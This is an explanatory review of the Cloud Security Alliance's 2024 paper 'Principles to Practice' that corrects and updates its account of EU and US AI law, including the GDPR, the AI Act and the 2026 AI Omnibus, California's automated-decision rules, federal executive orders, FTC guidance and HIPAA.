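# The Cloud Security Alliance's "Principles to Practice" paper on responsible AI regulation

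## What the paper is and what it sets out to do

*Principles to Practice: Responsible AI in a Dynamic Regulatory Environment*, by Maria Schwenger and Louis Pinault, is a 55-page overview of European and US law on artificial intelligence (AI), with advice for organizations on how to comply. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body for cloud security standards, published it in May 2024. Two months earlier, the European Parliament had adopted the AI Act, the EU law that sets duties for AI systems and models according to risk. The United States had no comparable federal statute. The paper deals mainly with generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, code or other content from patterns in their training data. About 35 of its pages cover laws, guidelines, liability and intellectual property, and about seven cover technical and organizational practice.

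### CSA and the working group

Security managers and cloud companies set up the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) in 2009, when many businesses were starting to rent computing power over the internet. In its founding announcement, CSA (2009) described itself as a not-for-profit that would promote good security practice in the cloud. Three security firms, PGP, Qualys and Zscaler, backed it, and its first white paper was to advise cloud customers and providers in 15 areas. The model has not changed much since. Volunteers in working groups write guidance that anyone can read for free. CSA also has corporate members, runs training and certification, and keeps a public registry of security assessments. It cannot make or enforce laws.

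The paper came out of the AI Safety Initiative, which the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, 2023) launched in December 2023 in partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The initiative was meant to give organizations of any size free guidelines and templates for using AI safely and lawfully, starting with generative AI. At the launch, CSA counted more than 1,500 expert participants in four working groups. In March 2026, CSA (2026) set up a separate foundation, CSAI, to continue the work.

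One of the four groups, the AI Governance and Compliance Working Group, produced *Principles to Practice*. On the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance & Compliance* page in April 2025, the group said it aimed to "shape policy, influence legislation" and set industry benchmarks. Anyone can join, with or without experience. Its fortnightly calls began in November 2023, about six months before the paper appeared. Schwenger, a security executive, is one of its co-chairs. The acknowledgments also list three contributors, 21 reviewers and two CSA staff members without naming their employers, so readers cannot tell which of them worked for companies that the laws in question would bind.

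That gap matters a little because people from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business sit on the leadership council of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative, and Schwenger and Pinault recommend the responsible-AI guidelines of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Still, "Principles to Practice" calls for more legislation soon, and it does not read as a plea for lighter rules.

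On the Cloud Security Alliance's *Principles to Practice* (2024) web page, CSA recommends the paper to senior executives, cloud security and AI professionals, and compliance managers. The page gives 5 May 2024 as the release date. The formal announcement came a day later, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2024) presented three papers together at the RSA Conference, a security trade event in San Francisco:

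- The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2024) covers core security work: protecting training data, securing models, and finding and repairing their weaknesses. A different working group wrote it, and it goes further into assigning tasks, with a chart of roles and measurable criteria for each responsibility.
- The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Resilience* (2024) comes from the same group as *Principles to Practice*. It goes through AI failures and regulation industry by industry and proposes a way to rate the quality of AI systems that borrows from biological evolution.

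*Principles to Practice* is the legal paper in a set of three, covering what the law requires of a model's owner. Readers who want to know how to secure a model would do better to start with the first of its two companion papers.

### Concepts the reader needs

Schwenger and Pinault write mainly about generative AI, but they also cover facial recognition, self-driving cars and robots. They switch between the wide and narrow senses of "AI" without much warning. The difference matters because much of the law they cover concerns software that sorts or scores people. For example, a program that ranks job applicants may fall under the strictest parts of the AI Act even if it generates no content.

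Training data are the examples from which a model learns, and outputs are what it produces when somebody uses it. Privacy law can apply to both. If a company trains a model on old customer emails, it has used personal data in training, and the model may later reveal a customer's address to a stranger. Prompts, the text users type into the model, can make the distinction less clear because a company may keep them and train on them later. Schwenger and Pinault make all of these points and explain well why the distinction causes trouble. A company can delete a row from a database, but they write that once a model has learned from that row, there is no reliable way to remove the information short of retraining the model from scratch.

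The AI Act assigns duties by role, so a company has to work out its role before it can find its duties. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses the system professionally. If a software firm sells a supermarket chain a tool for screening job applications, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A company that builds such a tool and uses it on its own applicants is both. Schwenger and Pinault list these roles along with importers and distributors, but they never define "provider" or "deployer", and in places they write "developers and users" instead.

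The last distinction is between what binds a company and what does not. Courts or authorities can enforce a statute, or a regulation made under one, directly against a company. An executive order instructs the federal government on the president's behalf, and it affects private firms mostly through what agencies then do. Agency guidance explains how an agency interprets an existing law or plans to enforce it. It creates no new duty, but a firm would be unwise to ignore it. A voluntary standard describes good practice and binds only those who agree to follow it, for instance by contract.

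In "Principles to Practice", Schwenger and Pinault distinguish binding rules from voluntary guidance, but not consistently. They note that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set no specific regulations, and that the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are non-binding. Yet under the label "Applicable regulations" they list model cards, which are short public documents stating a model's intended uses, training data, test results and limits, in a format no legislature wrote. Under the same label, in a passage on diversity in AI teams, they list a *Harvard Business Review* article. A compliance manager who copied these entries into a register of legal duties would be including items that are not law.

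### Scope

Early on, Schwenger and Pinault set out in a table what they cover and what they leave for "Future Considerations". In condensed form:

| Covered | Left for later |
|---|---|
| **US federal level:** executive orders on AI; bills in Congress, such as the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 | **Asia-Pacific:** China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India |
| **European Union:** the AI Act; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of data about identifiable people; policy papers such as the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | **Countries with emerging AI policies:** Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia |
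| **California:** the consumer privacy law of 2018 and the 2020 ballot measure that amended it (CCPA/CPRA) | **International bodies and standards:** the OECD, UNESCO, the Global Partnership on AI, ISO/IEC 42001, the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications |

The table is only a rough guide to the contents. Its right-hand column includes ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, and the OWASP list of common security weaknesses in applications built on language models, but Schwenger and Pinault still describe both some thirty pages later. They also return to the OECD's principles and quote a British copyright statute on computer-generated works.

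The paper also discusses laws that its table does not list. HIPAA, the 1996 US health privacy law, has its own section, and federal anti-discrimination law gets several pages. The table counts the EU's Ethics Guidelines as covered and names two executive orders, but the paper does not mention the Guidelines or the older order, on American leadership in AI, again.

The paper mainly covers the EU, the US federal government and California, and discusses other jurisdictions only briefly. The table is accurate for Asia, but a company with customers in South Korea or China will find only the names of the responsible ministries in the paper and nothing about the rules.

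### The argument

Schwenger and Pinault spread their argument over the summary, the introduction and the conclusion. Put in order, it has four steps.

1. Existing law already reaches AI, although legislators wrote it for other purposes. Privacy and anti-discrimination laws help decide where and how a company can use the technology.
2. These laws give no specific guidance on the problems peculiar to AI. They grant a person the right to have data deleted, for example, without telling a developer what to do about a model that has already learned from the data.
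3. Companies see generative AI as a competitive advantage and adopt it faster than legislators can respond. Attackers use it too.
4. Organizations therefore need to adopt responsible practices now, before legislators spell out what they must do.

The first step is the best supported. Schwenger and Pinault cite a lawsuit that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought without needing an AI statute. It accused iTutorGroup of using software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

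The second step fits the United States better than Europe. Schwenger and Pinault call the AI Act the first far-reaching legal framework and give it about eight pages, yet their conclusion refers to "the absence of comprehensive regulations". The two statements are partly compatible, since none of the Act's duties applied yet in May 2024. But a European reader who relied on the conclusion would underestimate how much the legislature had already decided.

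The evidence for the third step is thin. Schwenger and Pinault show the pace of the technology by linking to a Reuters report on a $100 billion data center project planned by Microsoft and OpenAI. That report is about investment, and they give no figures on how many companies were using generative AI or what they were using it for. The claim was plausible in 2024, and most readers would have accepted it, but the paper does not establish it.

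In the fourth step, Schwenger and Pinault ask organizations to act early, and they give three reasons. Acting early earns trust, lowers legal and financial risk, and leads to better systems, because diverse teams and human oversight catch faults sooner. They do not discuss the risk that a company pays for a review process and then finds that the eventual law requires a different one. Their advice to keep updating policies as the rules change reduces this risk but does not remove it. Early action seems safest where several laws already have similar requirements, such as keeping records of where training data came from, and riskier where the legal requirement is still undecided.

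In their conclusion, Schwenger and Pinault make three recommendations. Legislators should speed up AI legislation and tailor it to the particular risks of generative AI. Governments should harmonize their rules, because a patchwork leaves loopholes and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm across borders. Technical standards and good practices for building and managing AI should be developed further and used more widely. A compliance manager can do little about the first two. The paper's practical advice falls under the third, which explains why a survey of law ends with seven pages on bias audits, encryption and model cards.

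The page before the conclusion covers legal and ethical duties. Schwenger and Pinault write that legal duties come from established law on matters such as intellectual property, data privacy and non-discrimination, and that the law often lags behind the technology. In their account, ethical duties go beyond obeying the law and rest on wider social values. These duties cover bias, transparency, accountability and misuse, and are meant to guide conduct where the law is unclear. The two categories overlap, since both deal with bias.

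The distinction would have helped more at the start of the paper, because Schwenger and Pinault use "must" for both kinds of duty throughout, and readers have to work out each time which one is meant. Providers of certain AI systems "must" keep technical documentation, which is a legal requirement of the AI Act, and organizations "must proactively adopt ethical standards", which is the authors' opinion.

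### Disclaimers, and what kind of document this is

Schwenger and Pinault describe their paper as a high-level overview and a starting point, and say that it is not exhaustive. It is not legal advice, and they strongly recommend independent legal counsel for any specific question because how a law applies depends on the jurisdiction, the industry and the technology. In a "Safe Harbor Statement" like those in company reports to investors, they and CSA disclaim any responsibility for updating forward-looking statements and warn that these reflect their views only as of the date of publication. This is a significant reservation because the paper covers law that was still being made.

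The paper contains no new data and is not based on surveys, interviews with regulators or tests of systems. Its one case study describes an unnamed company that builds an image generator and publishes a model card for it. The case study reports no measured results, so it illustrates the advice but does not show that it works. Volunteers collected and summarized other people's material, with links in the text. The links vary in quality. Many lead to statutes and government agencies, and others to law firms' blogs, Wikipedia, the *New York Post* and, for the idea of insurance against AI errors, a LinkedIn post. Legal duties are best checked in the legal texts themselves, several of which have changed since May 2024.

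## Identifying duties under European law: the GDPR and the AI Act

A company that uses AI in the EU has two main laws to check. The GDPR has applied since 2018 to most organizations that handle data about people in the European Economic Area, including organizations based elsewhere. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models themselves, so a company can have duties under it without handling any personal data. "Principles to Practice" summarizes the GDPR's principles well but is wrong about when a company needs consent. Its account of the AI Act contains more mistakes, and the EU has since postponed some of the Act's most important dates.

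### Personal data and consent

Purpose limitation means a company may collect personal data only for specific purposes and reuse it only for compatible ones. Data minimization means it may collect no more than those purposes require. Suppose a retailer holds ten years of complaint emails and wants to train a customer-service chatbot on them. It has to ask whether training is compatible with its reason for collecting the emails, and whether the chatbot needs the customers' names and addresses. Schwenger and Pinault apply the same tests to prompts and add that the retailer has to set a time limit for keeping the data.

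Schwenger and Pinault then write, incorrectly, that the GDPR requires explicit consent for personal data used to train generative models. Under Article 6, a company needs only one of six lawful bases: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not override. Schwenger and Pinault mention legitimate interest themselves one page earlier. Explicit consent is a stricter standard for special cases such as health data, and even there it is only one of several exceptions that permit processing.

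Seven months after the paper appeared, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities sit, took up the question. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) confirms that the six bases have no order of rank and leaves it to the company to identify the right one. A company that relies on legitimate interest has to go through three steps:

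1. It names an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The Board gives the development of a chatbot to assist users as an example.
2. It shows that using these data serves the interest and that no less intrusive way would do.
3. It weighs its interest against those of the people in the data, which depends partly on what they could reasonably expect.

The retailer would probably struggle at the second step, because it could remove names and addresses before training. It has a stronger case at the third step than a firm that scrapes strangers' posts from the web, because it has a relationship with its customers. But few customers who complained about a late parcel will have expected their complaints to be used to train a chatbot. If the retailer fails the balancing test, it can add safeguards, but only those that go beyond what the GDPR already requires will count.

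Schwenger and Pinault err on the side of caution here, which can do harm. A developer that trains on public web text cannot ask millions of strangers for consent. It might abandon a project as unlawful when the law requires a documented balancing test, which the project might pass.

### Erasing data from a trained model

The GDPR lets people see the data a company holds about them, have errors corrected and, under certain conditions, have the data erased. A trained model has no single record to correct or delete, and Schwenger and Pinault warn that retraining it can have unintended side effects. They conclude that it is unclear whether erasure is technically feasible, and that companies have no established guidance on handling requests.

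An EDPB opinion now offers some guidance, starting with whether the model still holds personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract a person's training data from it or that a query could produce such data, even by accident. The company must support its claim of anonymity with documents, and authorities judge the claim case by case. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, so an erasure request applies only to the training set. Otherwise, the request extends to the model itself, and the opinion gives no technical method for carrying it out. The problem is therefore narrower than it looked in May 2024, but it remains open for any model that can repeat personal details from its training data.

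The right to erasure also depends on the lawful basis. A person who gave consent can withdraw it at any time, and Article 17 then normally requires the company to erase the data unless it has another basis. If the company relied on legitimate interest, the person has to object, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

Companies that buy a model have a related duty, which the paper does not cover. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the buyer to check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The buyer should ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has already found an infringement, and should check more thoroughly the riskier its own use of the model is.

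### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as an automatic refusal of a loan. Schwenger and Pinault first write that it requires the person's explicit consent for such decisions, but two pages later they describe it as a right to object, or opt out, which obliges companies to set up a human appeal process.

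Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, is "a prohibition with limited exceptions", according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. The exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the first and third, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A lender that fits none of the exceptions cannot comply by offering an opt-out, because the ban applies before anyone objects. A lender that can show the automation is necessary for the loan contract does not need consent.

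### A pending change to the GDPR

As of December 2026, the law on both questions is the same as when the paper appeared, but an amendment is pending. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package that includes a new Article 88c of the GDPR, which would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. Data protection authorities considered the article unnecessary in their joint opinion of February 2026, which *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* summarizes. The member states rejected it in an April draft, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

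Six months later, the article returned as Article 88bis in the negotiating position that member states agreed on 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that AI providers often rely on legitimate interest already, so the new article would mainly settle a legal dispute in their favor. *AI* (2026), by the privacy campaigners noyb, goes further. It argues that the text presumes that a company's interest prevails whenever it uses data for AI, and that the reference to the right to object adds nothing, since that right applies anyway. noyb is correct about the right to object, but the presumption is less certain because the article refers back to Article 6, and one could argue that the balancing test there still applies.

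The Commission also wanted to loosen Article 22. The Council's first draft dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027 and that the final negotiations can begin only after that. Until they end, companies have to work with the present text.

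### Risk levels and bans in the AI Act

Schwenger and Pinault worked from the text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) appeared in the Official Journal in July, two months after their paper, which is why they count deadlines in months from an unknown starting date. Most of their errors do not come from using the earlier text, since the articles they cite for fines and for innovation have the same numbers in the published Act.

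"Principles to Practice" describes the AI Act's four levels of risk. The Act bans practices with unacceptable risk, sets strict duties for high-risk systems, requires transparency about limited-risk systems such as chatbots, and leaves minimal-risk systems largely alone. The paper attributes this scheme to Article 9, but that article covers risk management within a single high-risk system. To classify a system, a company needs Articles 5, 6 and 50. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education and credit scoring. It can also be high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I. A system listed in Annex III can be exempt from high-risk status if it does only narrow or preparatory work, but not if it profiles people.

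Schwenger and Pinault write that high-risk systems must be "pre-approved before deployment", but for most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

Of the eight bans in the original Article 5, the paper describes four:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm;
- social scoring;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation;
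- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions.

"Principles to Practice" leaves out the AI Act's bans on crime prediction based only on profiling, untargeted scraping of face images to build databases, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and AI that exploits people's age, disability or poverty. An ordinary employer is more likely to break the ban on emotion recognition than any of the four bans the paper covers, for example by buying call-center software that rates how cheerful its staff sound.

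The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI that creates or alters realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider may not market a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to produce such material. A company that sells a general image generator therefore needs safeguards such as content filters and training the model to refuse.

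### Duties for high-risk systems

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider. For a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, Articles 9 to 15 mean the following:

- Article 9: identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life.
- Article 10: use training and test data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and check them for bias.
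- Article 11: write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date.
- Article 12: build in automatic logs of what the system does.
- Article 13: give deployers instructions that explain its abilities and limits.
- Article 14: design it so that a person can monitor, override and stop it.
- Article 15: make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and state its accuracy in the instructions.

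Schwenger and Pinault describe these articles twice, and the second, longer description is better. In the first, they wrongly write that Article 10 requires people to consent to the use of their data. The article instead allowed companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The AI Omnibus moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other kinds of AI. The permission applies only if anonymous or synthetic data would be inadequate, and the company must give no outsider access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

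"Principles to Practice" describes Articles 57 to 63 of the AI Act as requiring independent testing of high-risk systems and, a few pages later, as supporting innovation. The second description is correct. The articles set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out systems under an authority's supervision, and set rules for testing in real conditions. The duty to assess a system before sale is in Article 43.

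An importer brings a system from a non-EU company onto the EU market. It must check that the provider has done the assessment, written the documentation and added the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. It must also put its own name and address on the system and keep copies of the key documents. A distributor, which resells the system further down the supply chain, must check for the mark, the declaration of conformity and the instructions. Both must store the system properly and cooperate with authorities. The paper assigns distributors two duties that only importers have, putting their own name on the system and keeping copies of the key documents.

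More seriously, "Principles to Practice" has lists for providers, importers and distributors but none for deployers, the companies that use the systems. Deployers probably include most of the paper's readers. Article 26 of the AI Act appears only in the paper's list of fines. It requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must first assess the effects on fundamental rights.

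### Generative AI

Under Articles 53 and 55, Schwenger and Pinault list duties for high-risk systems, such as quality management and the CE mark. Those articles concern general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. In a paper about generative AI, this is the most unfortunate mistake, because it hides the rules that legislators wrote with generative AI in mind.

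Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are largely exempt from the first two duties. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

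The paper also barely mentions Article 50 of the AI Act, which binds many more companies. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes.

Schwenger and Pinault give providers of general-purpose models 36 months to comply with the AI Act. That deadline applies only to models already on the market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027. The duties apply to newer models from their release, so a company that released its first model in September 2025 and relied on the paper's deadline would have been in breach immediately.

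### Fines

The paper reports the three tiers of fines correctly. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking a ban, €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or incomplete information, whichever is higher in each case. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximums are therefore €70 million, €30 million and €10 million respectively.

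For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, the lower figure is the ceiling, which Schwenger and Pinault omit. The text of the AI Omnibus that Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) signed in July extends this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the small-firm category, but only for the two lower tiers. The effect is large:

| Breach | Large company, €1bn turnover | Small mid-cap, €100m turnover | Small firm, €20m turnover |
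|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €70m | €35m | €1.4m |
| Most other duties | €30m | €3m | €0.6m |
| False information | €10m | €1m | €0.2m |

These are maximum fines. Authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and what the company did to limit the harm. Under a separate regime, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

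### Dates now in force

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Under the dates the European Union set in 2024, those rules would have applied from August 2026, or August 2027 for products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is useful for checking individual articles, as it marks every addition and deletion. The timetable is now:

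| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; most rules on fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
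| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in products under Annex I |

The paper does not mention AI literacy, the first duty most companies faced under the AI Act. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Since the AI Omnibus, they only need to take measures to support their staff's learning, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

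High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Schwenger and Pinault put the cut-off at 24 months after the Act's entry into force, or August 2026, but it has since moved with the new dates. A firm that launches its hiring software in November 2027 and doesn't change the design can therefore keep selling it without meeting Articles 9 to 15. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must still comply by 2 August 2030.

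## Identifying duties under US law: California, other states and federal agencies

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR or the AI Act, so a company must work out its duties from state laws, laws for particular industries, and older federal statutes against discrimination and deception. Which of these apply depends largely on where the affected people live and what the AI helps to decide. "Principles to Practice" identifies most of the relevant statutes but misdescribes several, and the two federal AI policies it describes at greatest length are no longer in force.

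### Personal information in California

California's consumer privacy law (CCPA/CPRA) applies to for-profit businesses that operate in the state and meet at least one of three thresholds. "Principles to Practice" gives only one, annual revenue above $25 million, which has since risen slightly with inflation. The law also covers a business with lower revenue if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A "consumer" is any California resident, including an employee or job applicant.

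Californians can find out what personal information a business has collected about them, have it corrected or deleted, and opt out of its sale. Schwenger and Pinault apply these rights to AI. A business that trains a model on personal information has to disclose the categories of data, their sources and the purpose. If someone asks for a copy, the business may have to find that person's data in the training set, so it needs records of where the data came from. A model's output can also be personal information, so if a company sells deepfakes of a Californian, that person may be able to opt out of the sale.

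The law is narrower than "Principles to Practice" suggests. The right to delete covers only what a business collected from the person, so a retailer that trained a chatbot on complaint emails would have to delete a customer's emails on request, but not necessarily details about the customer that it bought from another company. The law also excludes most lawfully public information. A business has to tell people the purpose and keep to what that purpose reasonably requires, but it does not need consent or another legal basis before it starts training, as it would under the GDPR. A developer that trains on public web pages therefore has far fewer duties in California than in the EU.

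Since January 2025 the statute has made clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. That makes it harder for a company to argue that its duties end with the training set, although erasing a person's information from a trained model is as difficult in California as in Europe.

The law bans a business from discriminating against people for exercising their privacy rights, for example by charging a customer more because she asked it to delete her data. Schwenger and Pinault also misread this ban as a reason to remove bias from models.

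### California's rules on automated decisions

In *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023), the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, announced draft rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Schwenger and Pinault report that the rules require notice before use, a right to opt out, access to an explanation of the decision, and risk assessments. This is correct, although the risk assessment requirement was in a separate draft.

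*Principles to Practice* also says that people could opt out of decisions made "solely" by ADMT. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) also covered software that helps a person decide. The draft applied, for example, if a program ranked job applicants and a recruiter then chose among them, although a reader of the paper would have concluded that it did not.

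Elsewhere the paper lists a "California Automated Decision Making Act" of 2023, which does not exist. The link leads to the agency's announcement of the draft, which had no legal force and had not entered formal rulemaking.

The agency's board adopted the final rules in July 2025, and they are considerably weaker:

| | Draft, November 2023 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Software that makes a decision or helps a person make one | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
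| Decisions | Lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, work, health care, essential goods and services | Financial services, housing, education, work, health care |
| Monitoring | Opt-out for workers, job applicants, students and people in public places | No separate opt-out |
| Advertising and training | Opt-outs listed as options for the board | No separate opt-out |

The law firm Faegre Drinker calls the final definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) relatively narrow. The final rules do not mention artificial intelligence, a change that StateScoop attributes to pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups. But the California Privacy Protection Agency told a worried commenter that the rules still apply when a business uses AI to make a significant decision.

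Human involvement takes a tool outside the ADMT rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves every rejection without looking at the applications would not meet these conditions.

The exceptions to the opt-out have changed as well. Under the draft, a business could refuse an opt-out if it had no reasonable alternative, such as when it had to screen thousands of résumés within hours to fill a job the same day. Under the final rules, a business generally need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An employer also need not offer one for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer still has to give notice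 and explain its use of the tool on request.

The compliance dates are in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025):

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Risk assessments begin |
| 1 January 2027 | ADMT rules apply to significant decisions |
| 1 April 2028 | Businesses attest to their risk assessments and submit a summary; first cybersecurity audit certifications, from businesses with revenue above $100 million |
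| 1 April 2029 | Audit certifications from businesses with revenue of $50 million to $100 million |
| 1 April 2030 | Audit certifications from smaller businesses that must carry out audits |

Some uses that people no longer have a right to opt out of, including certain kinds of workplace monitoring and model training, still require a risk assessment. A company that checks only the ADMT rules will miss that duty.

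### Biden's executive order

Schwenger and Pinault describe President Biden's October 2023 order as a plan for guidelines and good practice that set no specific regulations. This is mostly right, but it omits the part aimed most directly at AI companies. In section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

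President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under it, but a company should no longer list the order as a source of duties.

The paper also attributes to the order a statement that "existing legal frameworks for intellectual property may not be perfectly suited" to AI, and quotes a call for "clear and consistent guidance". Neither phrase appears in the order or in the fact sheet that the paper links, the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which does not mention intellectual property.

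The paper's summary of the order's instructions on intellectual property is also wrong. According to Schwenger and Pinault, Biden gave several agencies, including the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office, one year to make recommendations. Section 5.2 instead contains these instructions:

- The Patent and Trademark Office had 120 days to publish guidance on inventions made with AI, and 270 days to publish further guidance on AI and intellectual property.
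- Its director had to consult the Copyright Office and send the president recommendations on copyright within 270 days, or within 180 days of the Copyright Office's own study, whichever came later.
- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to develop a program against AI-related theft of intellectual property.

### Rules for federal agencies and warnings to companies

In section 10.1 of his order, Biden also told the White House budget office to write rules for the government's own use of AI. The office published them in March 2024. Schwenger and Pinault report that agencies had until 1 December 2024 to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and normally had to stop using a system that did not meet the requirements. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish an inventory of its AI uses.

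The budget office replaced this policy in April 2025. The new version keeps the chief AI officers and the inventories, and requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI. It matters to private companies mainly when they sell to federal agencies, which may ask for test results and documentation before buying.

The Homeland Security policy in the paper applies to the department's staff. They may not enter data about individuals, even if anonymized, into commercial generative AI tools, or use those tools for benefits decisions or law enforcement investigations. They must opt out of letting the vendor train on their inputs where possible, and have experts review the results before official use. Schwenger and Pinault do not make clear enough that the policy does not bind private companies, though it would be a sensible first draft of a company's own staff policy.

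The two warnings from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, apply directly to private companies. In January 2024 the FTC told companies that rent out AI models to keep their promises about customers' data, wherever those promises appear. In February it warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changes its terms so that it can train on data it has already collected. If a retailer promised to use complaint emails only to resolve complaints, it cannot remove that promise and train a chatbot on the old emails.

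These warnings are guidance, but the statute behind them, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, does not depend on Biden's order. The FTC can also demand more than a corrected privacy policy. In 2021, it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition models the company had built with users' photos.

### Health data

HIPAA binds health providers, insurers and the clearinghouses that process their claims. Schwenger and Pinault list only these groups, but the law also binds business associates, the contractors that handle patient data for those groups. The omission is strange in a paper from a cloud security body, since a cloud or AI company that stores a hospital's patient records is normally a business associate. The hospital needs a contract with the company before sending it any records.

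The paper's general advice is sound: use no more patient data than necessary, control and log access, and check whether a model can reveal who was in its training data. Several of its specific claims are wrong:

- HIPAA contains no "right to an explanation" of an AI output. Patients can see their records, ask for corrections and get a list of certain disclosures, as Schwenger and Pinault themselves write earlier in the section.
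- HIPAA does not require a patient's consent for AI-assisted diagnosis. A provider may use patient data for treatment without special authorization, with or without AI. State law or professional rules may still require the doctor to tell the patient.
- Generative AI may produce protected health information. A tool that drafts a doctor's notes does so every time, and HIPAA allows it if the provider protects the notes like other records.
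- HIPAA does not restrict the sharing of properly de-identified data. Schwenger and Pinault write that restrictions apply "even if anonymized", although they are right that removing names alone is often not enough.

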